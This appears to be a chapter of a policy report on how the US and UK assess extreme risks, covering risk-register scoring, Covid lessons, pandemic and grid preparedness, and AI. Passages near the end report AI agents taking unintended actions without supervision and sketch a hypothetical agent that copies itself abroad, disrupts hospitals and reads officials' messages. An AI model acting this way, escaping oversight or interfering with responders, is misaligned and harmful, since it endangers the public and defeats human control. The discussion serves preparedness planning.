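FEMA would have to lead the exercise and help write the annexes, but its future was in doubt for much of 2025 and 2026. Trump called for the agency's dissolution in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). By contrast, a House committee voted 57 to 3 in September 2025 for a bill to give FEMA cabinet-level status, according to *Legislative Update MY26* (2026) from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers. The bill was still waiting for a vote of the full House in early 2026.

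In August 2026, Frank (2026) reported in *GAO* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned of "critically low staffing" at FEMA and thought the agency was at risk of failure. Grawert and Abazajian (2026) argue in *Administration's Arbitrary, Unlawful Cuts to FEMA Funding and Staff Threaten American Communities* that cuts to FEMA's funding and staff limited its ability to respond to disasters and went far beyond the president's authority. They write for the Brennan Center, which campaigns against what it sees as abuses of executive power, but the auditors' findings support the first part of their argument. According to Brown (2026), in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, the agency was rebuilding by September, though states still did not know how much federal help to expect.

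An agency short of staff will probably put this year's hurricanes ahead of an annex with no deadline. But the cuts can't be the whole explanation, because the Biden administration had two years to write the annexes before Trump took office, and there is no public sign that it did.

### How far the law has worked

Carson and Rogers were right that a law could produce an assessment. Officials commissioned RAND's work specifically because the Act required it, and no earlier administration had produced anything comparable. Congress dropped the continuity review that Carson and Rogers wanted. Their most important aim was a plan for dealing with the disasters, and judging by the public record, that aim has not been met.

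The law has also lasted, as its supporters hoped. Trump's order told officials to review 13 earlier presidential policies for possible revision or replacement. One was a continuity-of-government policy that President Joe Biden had issued two months earlier, on the day before he left office. Presidents have also created and dissolved pandemic offices. Trump could not remove the Act by order, because only Congress can repeal it.

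But the Act can remain in force without having much influence. The 2026 strategy did not have to take the assessment into account, and the next assessment is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is adequate for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI, especially since Willis and colleagues had so little evidence about AI in 2024.

A firm deadline would probably help, although officials missed the deadlines for the strategy and the register. Congress would also need to ask for the annexes and read them, in a classified version if necessary. Most of the needed changes were already drafted in Portman and Peters's original bill, which included a date for the strategy, a public version and a named committee to support the work.

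## Can national risk registers capture extreme risks?

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. It ranks catastrophes by probability alongside train crashes, bank failures and plant pests, although RAND's researchers thought that ranking catastrophes this way would mislead more than it informed. Its method is useful for planning the response to emergencies that the country can expect to survive. But it gives the same impact score to a disaster that kills several thousand people and one that kills everybody, and it excludes some of the worst possibilities before scoring.

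### How officials score a risk

Every risk has an owner, usually a ministry, whose officials begin by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario. Under internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they had to make it "challenging yet plausible" and draw on material such as intelligence reports, accurate data and historical precedent. Using the same rule for every risk makes comparisons fairer. If one ministry described a typical rail accident and another described the worst pandemic it could imagine, their scores would differ mostly because of the choice of scenario.

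In the UK government's 2026 pandemic entry, officials plan for "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a possible future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. In their scenario, up to half the population (about 34 million people) falls ill, and health and care services face much heavier demand for several years.

Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For disease X they chose the 5% to 25% band, which scores 4 out of 5. If the danger stays constant, this means a chance of between 1% and 6% each year, and at least 64% over a century.

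Terrorist attacks and other malicious acts need a different calculation, because past frequency is a poor guide to what attackers will do next. Officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets, and look only two years ahead. According to further guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for intent and capability, while the government's centre for protecting infrastructure usually agreed the vulnerability score.

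Officials then assess impact across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) describes combining the seven scores into one. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score. That should help with disasters that are severe in one dimension and mild in others, since an average would make them look moderate.

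The table gives the likelihood bands, with the 2023 edition's thresholds for deaths and economic cost.

| Score | Likelihood in the assessment period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

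The thresholds seem not to have changed since. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the 2026 figure for a "moderate" cyber attack as up to 200 deaths, which is also the upper limit for a score of 3 in the table.

Finally, outside experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the scenario and its scores, looking for weak evidence and inconsistencies between risks. Officials then plot each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. Disease X has the top impact score, but it would have reached the top band for deaths even if it killed only one in 34,000 patients.

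### Where Ord's estimates would fall

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known estimates of existential risk. Ord estimated the total risk over the next century at 1 in 6. The two largest risks were unaligned AI (AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human interests), at 1 in 10, and engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30.

These figures need converting to fit the register's scale. The earlier calculation for a five-year parliament, which assumes a constant risk, gives 1 − 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.5%, for unaligned AI. The table also shows results for 25 years.

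| Ord's estimate | Over a century | Over five years | Score | Over 25 years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All existential risk | 1 in 6 | 0.9% | 2 | 4.5% | 3 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 2 | 2.6% | 3 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.17% | 1 | 0.8% | 2 |

Officials would probably treat the deliberate release of an engineered virus as a malicious risk. Its chance over two years would be only about 0.07%, which falls in the lowest likelihood band. That band has no lower limit, so it would also include the impact of a 3 km asteroid, based on the frequencies RAND reported, even though Ord's estimate makes a catastrophic engineered pandemic more than 3,000 times as likely over five years.

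The impact scale has the opposite problem, because its highest band has no upper limit. Below that, each band's upper limit for deaths is five times the previous band's. If officials continued this pattern, a disaster that killed between 1,001 and 5,000 people would score 5, and one that killed all 69 million people in Britain would score 11. The actual scale stops at 5, so both get the same score.

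A risk register's grid can put risks in the wrong order because its impact score has a maximum. An accident with a 20% chance of killing 1,500 people would cause 300 deaths on average, while an engineered pandemic with a 0.17% chance of killing everyone in Britain would cause about 117,000. Both get the maximum impact score, but the accident gets a much higher likelihood score, so it looks like the more serious risk.

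The size of that gap depends on Ord's estimates, which are one author's judgements. If they were all ten times too high, every five-year figure in the table would fall into the lowest band. The gap also depends on the assumption that the danger is constant over time. If all the risk from unaligned AI fell within the next 20 years, its five-year chance would be 2.6% and its score would rise to 3. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. He does not appear to have published a new set of estimates.

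The ceiling on impact is a problem whatever the right probabilities are. Even someone who thinks Ord is far too pessimistic would want a method that could distinguish a severe accident from the end of the country.

### What the scenarios leave out

Many extreme risks are never scored, because officials remove "highly unlikely" variations when they choose a scenario for each risk. In 2023, for example, officials gave the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory an impact score of 2, which for deaths means between 9 and 40, and put its likelihood below 0.2%. Those scores suit a leak that infects a few workers and their contacts. A leak that started a pandemic would be less likely but could be many thousands of times worse, and a single scenario cannot represent both.

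The volcanic entry has a similar gap. It covers only disrupted air traffic and includes no worse scenario in which an eruption ruins harvests worldwide. Its impact score in 2023 was 3.

Officials also focus on harm within Britain, even when the disaster happens abroad. "Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK" scored 4 for impact in 2023, one step below the maximum, and the 2026 grid again places it below the top level. That is reasonable for a limited exchange between two distant countries, but much too low for a war large enough to cut food production worldwide. The score also does not measure deaths in other countries. Counting domestic harm makes sense for a government trying to protect its own residents, but it gives officials little reason to notice the dangers for which international prevention would do the most good.

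The public register has further limits that the classified assessment may not share. It does not list some sensitive risks individually, so officials may well have assessed a nuclear attack on Britain in secret. In 2023 they also grouped certain sensitive risks and plotted each group's average score. Outsiders would struggle to detect an extreme scenario in one of these groups, because milder scenarios would lower the average.

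### The estimate of 100 deaths

The best-known failure of the British method involved a risk already on the register. Before Covid-19, officials assessed pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases separately. They estimated that an influenza pandemic could infect half the population and kill hundreds of thousands of people. For a new disease, the 2017 edition projected several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

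On today's scale for deaths, the estimate of 100 scores 3. If the bands continued upwards, the actual toll would score 8. The estimate was therefore five steps too low, but the scale stops at 5, so it can show only two of those steps.

The rule for choosing scenarios probably contributed. The UK government's 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* covered events "reasonably likely to happen" within five years and excluded "highly implausible scenarios". The most recent new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused very few cases in Britain. Officials relying on precedent could easily have concluded that the next one would also cause few cases there.

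Critics have drawn different lessons from this. Hilton and Baylon, writing during the first year of the pandemic, mainly criticised the process, for example for using too little outside expertise and having no check on departments' plans. The House of Lords committee doubted that better forecasting would be enough, because the next disaster might not resemble anything on the list. It also objected that the assessment was secret and that officials judged likelihood over too short a period. The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and blamed too much reliance on a single scenario. It recommended a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, with more attention to prevention, long-term dangers and how one emergency can worsen another.

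The Inquiry's explanation fits the estimate best. Officials had imagined a virus that spread through the whole population and a new disease with no vaccine, but they had not combined the two. Outside experts might have pointed this out, but only if someone had asked them to question the choice of scenarios as well as the scores. The committee's argument for general resilience is harder to test against this case, because more general preparation would have helped with Covid-19 whether or not anyone had predicted it.

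In the 2023 register, the government defended part of the old approach, arguing that any disease spread by breathing would share features with influenza, so plans for the two should overlap considerably. Plans for hospital beds and staff absences do overlap, but a plan that assumed a new disease would kill 100 people gave nobody a reason to prepare to stop its spread. Officials have since replaced influenza with a more generic pandemic scenario, which became disease X.

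### How far officials have repaired the method

The government described the 2023 changes as the most substantial review of the assessment since it began. The Royal Academy of Engineering provided outside challenge, and its report *Building resilience* draws lessons from the review. The foreword says that engineered systems have become safer in large part because of lessons from past tragedies, which extreme risks rarely offer.

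One fix was to lengthen the period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, partly a return to earlier practice, since the 2015 edition also covered five years. As the table of Ord's estimates shows, a 25-year period would raise each of his figures by one band. It would also make many ordinary emergencies close to certain, so officials would struggle to distinguish a flood expected every decade from one expected every year. A separate long-term assessment for rare events would avoid this problem and give officials somewhere to record growing dangers.

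Officials can now also write more than one scenario for a risk if the versions would have substantially different effects or need different plans. They mostly do this to separate types of event, such as coastal, river and surface water flooding. Only a few entries distinguish events by size, such as regional and national power cuts, or small, medium and large attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The guide to the 2026 edition gives only one pandemic scenario, with a note that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than 50%. But planners also need to know how the response would change if the disease killed 10% of patients.

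Progress on combinations of risks is harder to judge. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament that policymakers are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks during every update. The 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios, which is few compared with the possible combinations of 87 risks, though nobody could usefully plan for all of them.

The register's reporting of uncertainty has improved more clearly. Since 2023, the entry for each risk has included lines around its position on the grid to show how confident officials are about its likelihood and impact. Officials base the lines on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the scores. For an extreme risk, however, the most important uncertainty is often how much worse the disaster might be than the scenario. The lines can't show this because they can't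 extend above the maximum score of 5.

The vulnerability ratings Ord proposed exist only in part. For terrorism and cyber attacks, vulnerability affects the likelihood score, but natural hazards and accidents have no separate score for it. A vulnerability rating would be especially useful for disasters whose probability nobody can estimate well, because officials can check how many weeks of food the country holds without knowing what might interrupt the supply.

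None of these changes removes the upper limit on impact. Adding categories for disasters that kill 100,000 or ten million people would take little effort and would not require more accurate estimates of their likelihood.

### The register as a planning tool

Officials reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that they never intended the register to forecast everything. The 2023 edition states that the assessment "does not aim to capture every risk". Officials choose a representative set of emergencies and look for consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of essential services. They then build capabilities that would help with those consequences whatever the cause. Similarly, the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) describes the health agency's scenarios as a considered view of the worst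 plausible version of a hazard, not a prediction of what is most likely.

On this view, leaving out extremes is sensible. A scenario in which everybody dies doesn't help a local council decide how many temporary beds to buy. If every entry described the worst event imaginable, ministers could not decide how much preparation was proportionate, and emergency planners might stop taking the register seriously.

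The defence is weaker on two points. A representative set of scenarios has to cover the size of emergencies as well as their type, because officials use it to decide how much of each capability the country needs. A food stock that lasts two weeks may cover a brief shortage, but it is of limited use if harvests fail for two years. The register also deals mainly with responding to emergencies, whereas the only useful policy for human extinction is prevention. Leaving extinction out of the register does no harm as long as another part of government assesses it, but in 2022 Hargreaves knew of no work on existential risks as a group.

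Planning is also hard to separate from forecasting in practice. The government publishes a list of the country's most significant risks based on likelihood and impact, and the guide to the register tells businesses and local planners to use the scores to set priorities. People who follow this advice will reasonably assume that a risk missing from the list matters less than those on it.

### How other countries assess their risks

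Switzerland's civil protection office measures damage on a scale better suited to very large disasters. In its 2020 national risk analysis, it estimated how often each of 44 hazards would occur. It measured their harm with 12 indicators, including deaths, supply interruptions and lost trust in the state, and converted the results into Swiss francs. A disaster that does a thousand times more damage can therefore appear a thousand times more costly. The office describes three levels of severity for each hazard, the highest being "extreme", but it compares hazards using the middle one. Converting deaths and public trust into money requires debatable judgements, but the British scale relies on such judgements too, for instance that 1,000 deaths are about as serious as a loss of billions of pounds.

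In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes and public bodies, including the national public health institute, prepares the risk assessment for the government. Specialists therefore help choose and write the scenarios, whereas British experts mostly challenge what departments have written. Like their British counterparts, Dutch analysts look about five years ahead and use five levels of impact. The highest level is "catastrophic", so they have the same difficulty with anything far above it.

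New Zealand's government long kept its national risk register classified, so outside researchers could not check which extreme risks officials had assessed or what assumptions they had made. Two of those researchers, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, have written the most direct critique of national risk assessments as a way of dealing with extreme risks.

In *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (2023), Boyd and Wilson argued that the main faults of national risk assessments are that governments do not justify the basic assumptions and leave out almost all of the largest risks. To illustrate the first fault, Boyd and Wilson took a set of example risks and varied the time horizon, the discount rate (how much less a future harm counts than a present one), the choice of scenario and the decision rule. The importance of each risk changed with the assumptions. A minister who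 sees only the final ranking would not know that equally defensible assumptions might have put a different risk first.

Boyd and Wilson counted only harm to people alive at the time and applied substantial discount rates, both of which make extinction seem less important. They still found that global catastrophic and existential risks mattered far more than their absence from national registers would suggest, so their argument does not depend on caring about distant generations. Their calculation needs an estimate of how likely these catastrophes are, so it has the same weakness as Ord's figures. But a risk that could kill everyone remains important even at quite low probabilities, and leaving it off a register amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

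Boyd and Wilson wanted governments to discuss the assumptions with experts and the public before ranking risks, and proposed an interactive tool to show how each choice affected the result. This would make disagreements visible but would not settle them. It would also require the public to engage with technical questions such as discount rates, which is a lot to expect. Publishing the assumptions for specialists to criticise would be a more modest first step, and Britain has done more of this than New Zealand did.

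### Where AI fits

The 2023 British register no longer covered chronic risks such as AI, because officials had decided to limit it to acute risks and assess chronic ones separately. They still included short descriptions of four chronic risks, including AI, and mentioned that AI might increase disinformation or, if handled badly, make the economy less competitive. They also repeated a promise to set up a central team to identify and monitor risks from AI.

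The UK government published the separate assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It covers 26 long-term problems, including climate change, antibiotic resistance, an ageing population and the "use and capability" of AI. The government did not score likelihood, because it thought probabilities worked less well for problems that are continuous and affect whole systems. It gathered evidence, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect one another. One example combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of cyber security staff, so that many firms cannot defend themselves.

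Unlike the register, this approach can follow a danger for 20 years or more, but it may not bring out the most extreme outcomes. Under the workshop instructions, discussions should avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", and the organiser should steer them back if they go too far either way. Participants should also not reject ideas as too improbable. A group could follow all of this advice and discuss human extinction, but a cautious organiser would have good grounds for changing the subject.

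The analysis also leaves open what the government will do, because the measures it lists are examples and may not be current policy. In April 2026, four MPs from different parties asked the government to give Parliament and the public its analysis for managing the technology risks on the list, including those from AI (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

Officials have considered the more extreme possibilities outside the national register. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say whether it would, but replied that AI was already a chronic risk and that the science department kept its own AI risk register, which included loss of control. The department does not appear to have published these scenarios, so hospitals, power companies and local planners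 cannot use them to prepare.

The 2026 edition came out five months later and still treated AI as a chronic risk. It has new entries for failures of digital systems and data centres, and the guide explains that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. Whenever officials update the entry for an acute risk, they have to consider how chronic risks such as AI might make it worse. This works for cyber attacks, which already have entries, but not for loss of control, because the register has no entry for it to update.

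Events that summer made the classification difficult to defend. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about several incidents in which AI agents, left to work for hours or days with little or no supervision, took consequential actions that their operators did not intend. These were discrete events, not gradual damage, and a more serious one would need an emergency response.

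The British government has begun to plan for a loss of control over AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, named this as a risk to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It also announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which officials thought could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually face. This is much closer to how governments treat an acute risk, although the announcement did not promise an entry in the register.

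Writing an entry for loss of control of AI would expose most of the method's weaknesses. Minor incidents have already happened, so their likelihood would belong in the top band. On Ord's estimate, an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI would score 2 for likelihood. A single reasonable worst-case scenario would fall somewhere between the two, so planners would learn little about either. Officials would also need to decide whether to assess loss of control as an accident over five years or with the method they use for attackers, since an AI agent may actively get around security measures.

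Governments would also need to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British AI policy, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and thresholds for risk.

The warnings have since become more direct. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduced a hearing on 30 November at which the prime minister read from a letter by the AI Security Institute. The institute's scientists believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Cabinet Office's review of the assessment's methods, with changes due from 2027, would be an obvious opportunity to add several separate scenarios for loss of control.

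## Should governments prepare for named risks or for any disruption?

In 2021, a House of Lords committee wanted the government to build general resilience instead of trying to forecast separate risks. *Future Proof*, by Ord and colleagues, had proposed measures specifically against biological threats and AI. The two positions overlap, since the committee also wanted more prevention and *Future Proof* also covers the electricity grid. But general capacity mostly limits the damage from a disaster, whereas many targeted measures are meant to prevent one.

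### The case for general resilience

Many disasters have similar consequences. A cyber attack, a solar storm and a flood can all cut off electricity, water and telephones. A council that can shelter people, feed them and contact them without mobile phones can help in all three. Letwin told the House of Lords committee that Britain was weakest at flexible responses that "do not depend on having guessed what will happen".

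Several of the committee's witnesses thought efficiency had made the country fragile. Resilience First, a business group, wanted firms to hold more supplies "just in case" instead of relying on "just in time" deliveries. The National Resilience Committee made the same argument in November 2026, and reported that Britain's last antibiotic factory had closed the year before. Britain gets 80% of the active ingredient for its penicillin antibiotics from abroad, and China is a major supplier of antibiotics generally. A war, a pandemic or a trade dispute could interrupt these supplies, and a larger stock would help in each case.

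Professor Tim Watson, a cyber security specialist at the University of Warwick, told the House of Lords committee that listing specific dangers is useful, but that optimising for them often damages general resilience. Britain's preparations for pandemic influenza partly support him. They included no plan for a lockdown, which became one of the main responses to Covid-19. But officials had also drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the initial framework for the Coronavirus Act 2020, according to the UK government (2026). The draft lacked some of the necessary powers, but using it was better than starting from nothing.

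### The case for naming the threat

General resilience helps a society recover from a disaster, but recovery is impossible after extinction. For the worst risks, Ord and colleagues therefore put much more weight on prevention, which requires knowing how a particular disaster might start. A large food reserve or a well-trained fire service, for example, would not stop anyone from building a dangerous virus.

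Research on a specific risk can also improve the response by producing new tools, while general preparedness mostly pays for more of the existing ones. Ord and colleagues pointed out that governments can quickly close schools or tell people to stay at home, but that these measures are less effective than vaccines, which take much longer to develop. They wanted new technology that would be both fast and effective.

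The cost estimates in *Future Proof* suggest that governments could afford both approaches. Excluding research funding, the biological and AI policies with estimates would cost £4.3 million a year, plus a one-off £3 million prize. The UK government's 2026 pandemic strategy has about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period. For most of these measures, money is probably easier to find than ministers' attention.

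A targeted approach requires somebody to choose the targets, and they may leave out a serious risk. Ord and colleagues concentrated on biology and AI partly because climate change and nuclear weapons already received more attention. Their choice of AI looks much better now than it would have to many ministers in 2021. But a government that prepared only for those two threats could still be surprised by a third.

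### An engineered pandemic

Once an engineered virus was spreading, general health capacity would save many lives, because laboratories, hospital beds and volunteers are useful whether a virus came from an animal or a terrorist. But even pandemic preparations are only partly general. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) lists five main routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. Some capabilities help with all five routes and others with only one; a stockpile of masks, for example, is of little use against a disease spread by mosquitoes.

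Exercise Pegasus tested much of this capacity in the autumn of 2025, and every government department took part, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants first dealt with the virus's emergence, then tried to contain it and finally to limit the harm as it spread.

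The organisers of Exercise Pegasus deliberately chose a threat that Britain had not faced before. The previous large exercise, described in Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), used pandemic influenza, which officials already expected. Pegasus was a sensible compromise between preparing for named risks and preparing for any disruption, because it used a specific disease to test capabilities that would also help against others.

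Most of the early findings concern general capacity. According to the UK government, officials and local responders needed clearer decision-making roles, and departments needed to coordinate better on which workers should get scarce protective equipment first. The exercise also showed that laboratories and the public health workforce need enough everyday capacity, and that ministers' decisions depended heavily on good data. The health department had already studied which legal powers it might need, and this proved valuable. It now plans to finish a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" by March 2027, with sections that ministers could select to suit the disease.

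These findings come from the government's own summary. In January 2026 a minister said that a final phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that a full report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The published scenario mentions no attacker, so Pegasus does not seem to have tested the response to a terrorist group that releases a virus in several cities at once, or chooses one that resists the drugs in the national stockpile.

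Only targeted measures can make such an attack less likely. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send, and researchers use it for ordinary work on medicines and crops. In principle, someone could use the same service to build a dangerous virus. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and investigate worrying matches. Ord and colleagues wanted all suppliers to screen orders, the same rules to apply to imported DNA, and regulations to cover the desktop machines that let laboratories make their own. If not all suppliers screened voluntarily, they wanted Britain to push for laws at home and abroad.

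The British science department published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance was voluntary. This is a serious weakness, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Compulsory screening could still miss a sequence unusual enough to match nothing on the list, but it would make an attack harder for people without the skill to design around it.

The government has done more about detecting new diseases. Ord and colleagues wanted a £3 million prize for work on clinical metagenomics, a technique that can identify an unknown infection. Laboratory staff take a sample from a patient, sequence the genetic material of every organism in it, and use software to find the closest matches in a database of pathogens. If hospitals had used the technique widely at the start of 2020, it would have shown that the virus behind Covid-19 resembled SARS but was new. Ord and colleagues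 estimated the cost at about £100 a sample.

The UK government funded a three-year programme by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) and the National Health Service to detect new diseases in hours instead of days. The programme is expanding from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30. UKHSA laboratories are also testing ways to find pathogens in sewage, and the agency plans to try aircraft wastewater. These systems could warn doctors early of a natural or engineered disease, but a hospital can only sequence samples from patients who come to it. A virus that spread for weeks before causing serious symptoms might already be widespread when the first result came back.

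Ord and colleagues also wanted one body to be responsible for all biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. They preferred a new National Centre for Biosecurity but would have accepted UKHSA. Britain has had a single Biological Security Strategy covering all three since 2018, and the government replaced the first version in 2023. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office reported progress on all 15 of the new strategy's outcomes. But the health department still leads on pandemics and the environment department on animal disease, with the Cabinet Office coordinating. The government is also spending £250 million over this Parliament on a biosecurity centre in Harlow, Essex, but this is mainly a research site and is not due to be fully operational until 2038.

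### A long national power failure

General preparedness is most useful in a long power cut, because people would need the same things whatever the cause. Households with water, food and a battery radio could look after themselves for a few days, so responders could concentrate on people who depend on medical equipment. Hospitals would need generators and fuel, and local officials would need a way to talk to one another. The Cabinet Office is upgrading an emergency voice network that covers 47 sites.

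But much general capacity depends on electricity. Ord and colleagues warned that a damaged grid could stop water purification, fuel distribution and communications, and that effective government would probably disappear. A generator is useless once its fuel runs out, and suppliers may be unable to pump more. Stockpiles therefore give engineers time to restore the grid, and engineers who have prepared well will need less of it.

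Preparing to restore power after a total shutdown is highly specific. Most power stations need electricity from elsewhere to start, so engineers have to begin with the few that can start alone, use them to power small sections of the network, and then join the sections together without overloading them. Under a standard the government set in 2021, Britain's electricity system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all of it within five days, by the end of 2026. Other planners can use these times, but engineers could miss them if an attack or a solar storm had destroyed equipment that takes months to replace.

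Ord and colleagues asked the government to pay for a comprehensive study of what the grid needed. They wanted better standards for identifying threats, a network of small local grids that could survive a long blackout, and secure wireless links so that operators could bypass damaged equipment. They thought the switch to renewable energy was a good time to make these changes, because companies would be rebuilding much of the network anyway.

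The government has acted on parts of this agenda. After a fire at the North Hyde substation closed Heathrow Airport in March 2025, ministers published a plan to make the power supply more resilient. They then published a four-year cyber security strategy for the energy sector in June 2026. A wider Energy Resilience Strategy was still to come in July, according to the Cabinet Office. None of these is quite the study that Ord and colleagues requested, though the wider strategy could serve much of the same purpose.

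### Losing control of an AI system

Suppose an AI agent copied itself to computers in several countries and began disrupting hospitals and electricity companies. Some general capacity would help. Hospitals that could work from paper records would keep treating patients, and engineers who could operate equipment by hand would keep some services running. Good preparation for a cyber attack would include much of this.

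But responders would also have to stop the system. They would need to find out where it was running, cancel its access to accounts and computers, and persuade or order companies to shut down the affected machines. They would need experts who understood what the system was trying to do, and probably help from its developer and from other governments. The system might also interfere with the response, for instance by reading officials' messages. Even a local emergency committee that handles floods well has none of the skills or legal powers to deal with this.

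If people permanently lost control of a much more capable AI system, even a well-planned response might fail, so governments would have to rely mostly on prevention, finding dangerous abilities or behaviour before a developer released the system. *Future Proof* proposed £600,000 a year for monitoring AI progress, £1.5 million for bringing technical experts into government and £200,000 for testing the security and safety of computer and AI systems throughout their working lives.

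Britain now does much of this through the AI Security Institute, which the government founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed in February 2025. Its technical researchers, including people from AI companies, test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber attacks or biological weapons, and study how people can keep AI under control. In December 2025 the institute published a report on trends in the abilities of leading models, which is close to the monitoring that Ord and colleagues wanted. The effort is far larger than they proposed, and the taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million.

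The institute has two important limits. When the government founded it, developers gave it access to their models voluntarily, and it had no power to block a release. It is also a single organisation, whereas Ord and colleagues wanted technical staff in Parliament and in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. If an expert at the institute warns that a system may escape human control, the energy department still has to work out which equipment to disconnect.

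Planning for the response to AI incidents is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced work on incidents involving AI agents. Three months earlier, its report on the Resilience Action Plan had discussed AI mainly as a danger to the economy, jobs and social trust, with cyber attacks and fake videos as examples. A government could adopt every general measure in that plan without settling who has the authority to shut down a data centre.

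### What happened to *Future Proof*'s proposals

The table covers the main targeted measures, apart from the proposal on nuclear weapons.

| Proposal in 2021 | Requested cost | Later action | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body for all biological threats | £1 million a year | One strategy, but several departments share responsibility | In part |
| Prize for metagenomics | £3 million once | A funded programme in hospitals | Yes, by another method |
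| Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer | £1 million a year | The 2023 strategy promised a council with the same name | At least in part |
| Screening of all DNA orders | No estimate | Voluntary guidance in 2024 | In part |
| Study of grid resilience | No estimate | A cyber security strategy, with a wider energy strategy due | In part |
| Permanent red team | £800,000 a year | A team challenged the assessment of 23 response capabilities | In part |
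| Tracking of AI progress | £600,000 a year | AI Security Institute | Yes |
| Technical AI staff in government | £1.5 million a year | Staff at the institute | In part |
| Lifelong testing of computer and AI systems | £200,000 a year | The institute tests developers' models | In part |
| New definition of lethal autonomous weapons | No estimate | The government declined to adopt an official definition | No |

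The red team shows that a recommendation met "in part" can still be far from what was proposed. Ord and colleagues wanted a permanent group that would frequently simulate disasters, such as a virus release or a long loss of internet access, and make sure senior officials acted on the results. The 2026 team questioned an internal assessment, which is different from making ministers and officials work through a crisis. Ord and colleagues also warned that a red team could create a false sense of security if its members did not know the subject well.

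It is hard to say how much of this progress resulted from *Future Proof*, because others had already made several of the same proposals. A parliamentary committee had called for a national biosecurity centre in December 2020, and the government's foreign and security policy review had named red-teaming as a priority in March 2021. Covid-19 also gave ministers a strong reason to improve disease surveillance, regardless of *Future Proof*. The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) attributes its lessons to the pandemic, the Covid-19 Inquiry and Pegasus.

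The best evidence of *Future Proof*'s influence concerns AI and the Biosecurity Leadership Council, a name that also appears in the report. Jade Leung, who contributed to the report's chapter on AI, later became the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord and two co-authors repeated their requests for AI monitoring and technical expertise, and welcomed the government's statement that it took the long-term risk from non-aligned AI seriously. But ministers founded the institute more than two years after *Future Proof*, when ChatGPT had made AI a much bigger political issue. Ord and colleagues probably helped to prepare the ideas and some of the people, but it was events that persuaded the government to fund them.

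### Food after a loss of sunlight

Neither approach has produced much visible planning for a worldwide failure of harvests. Soot from burning cities after a nuclear war, or sulphur from a huge volcanic eruption, could block enough sunlight to damage crops for several years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the effects of nuclear war on farming and fishing, and estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

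General food preparedness would help only at the beginning. Switzerland, for example, requires companies to hold reserves of staple foods, generally enough for three or four months. Suppose a country normally grows 60% of its food, then loses half its harvest and all its imports. It would lack 70% of its usual supply, so a reserve equal to three months' normal consumption would fill the gap for a little over four months. Rationing could make the reserve last longer, but not through several years of such shortages.

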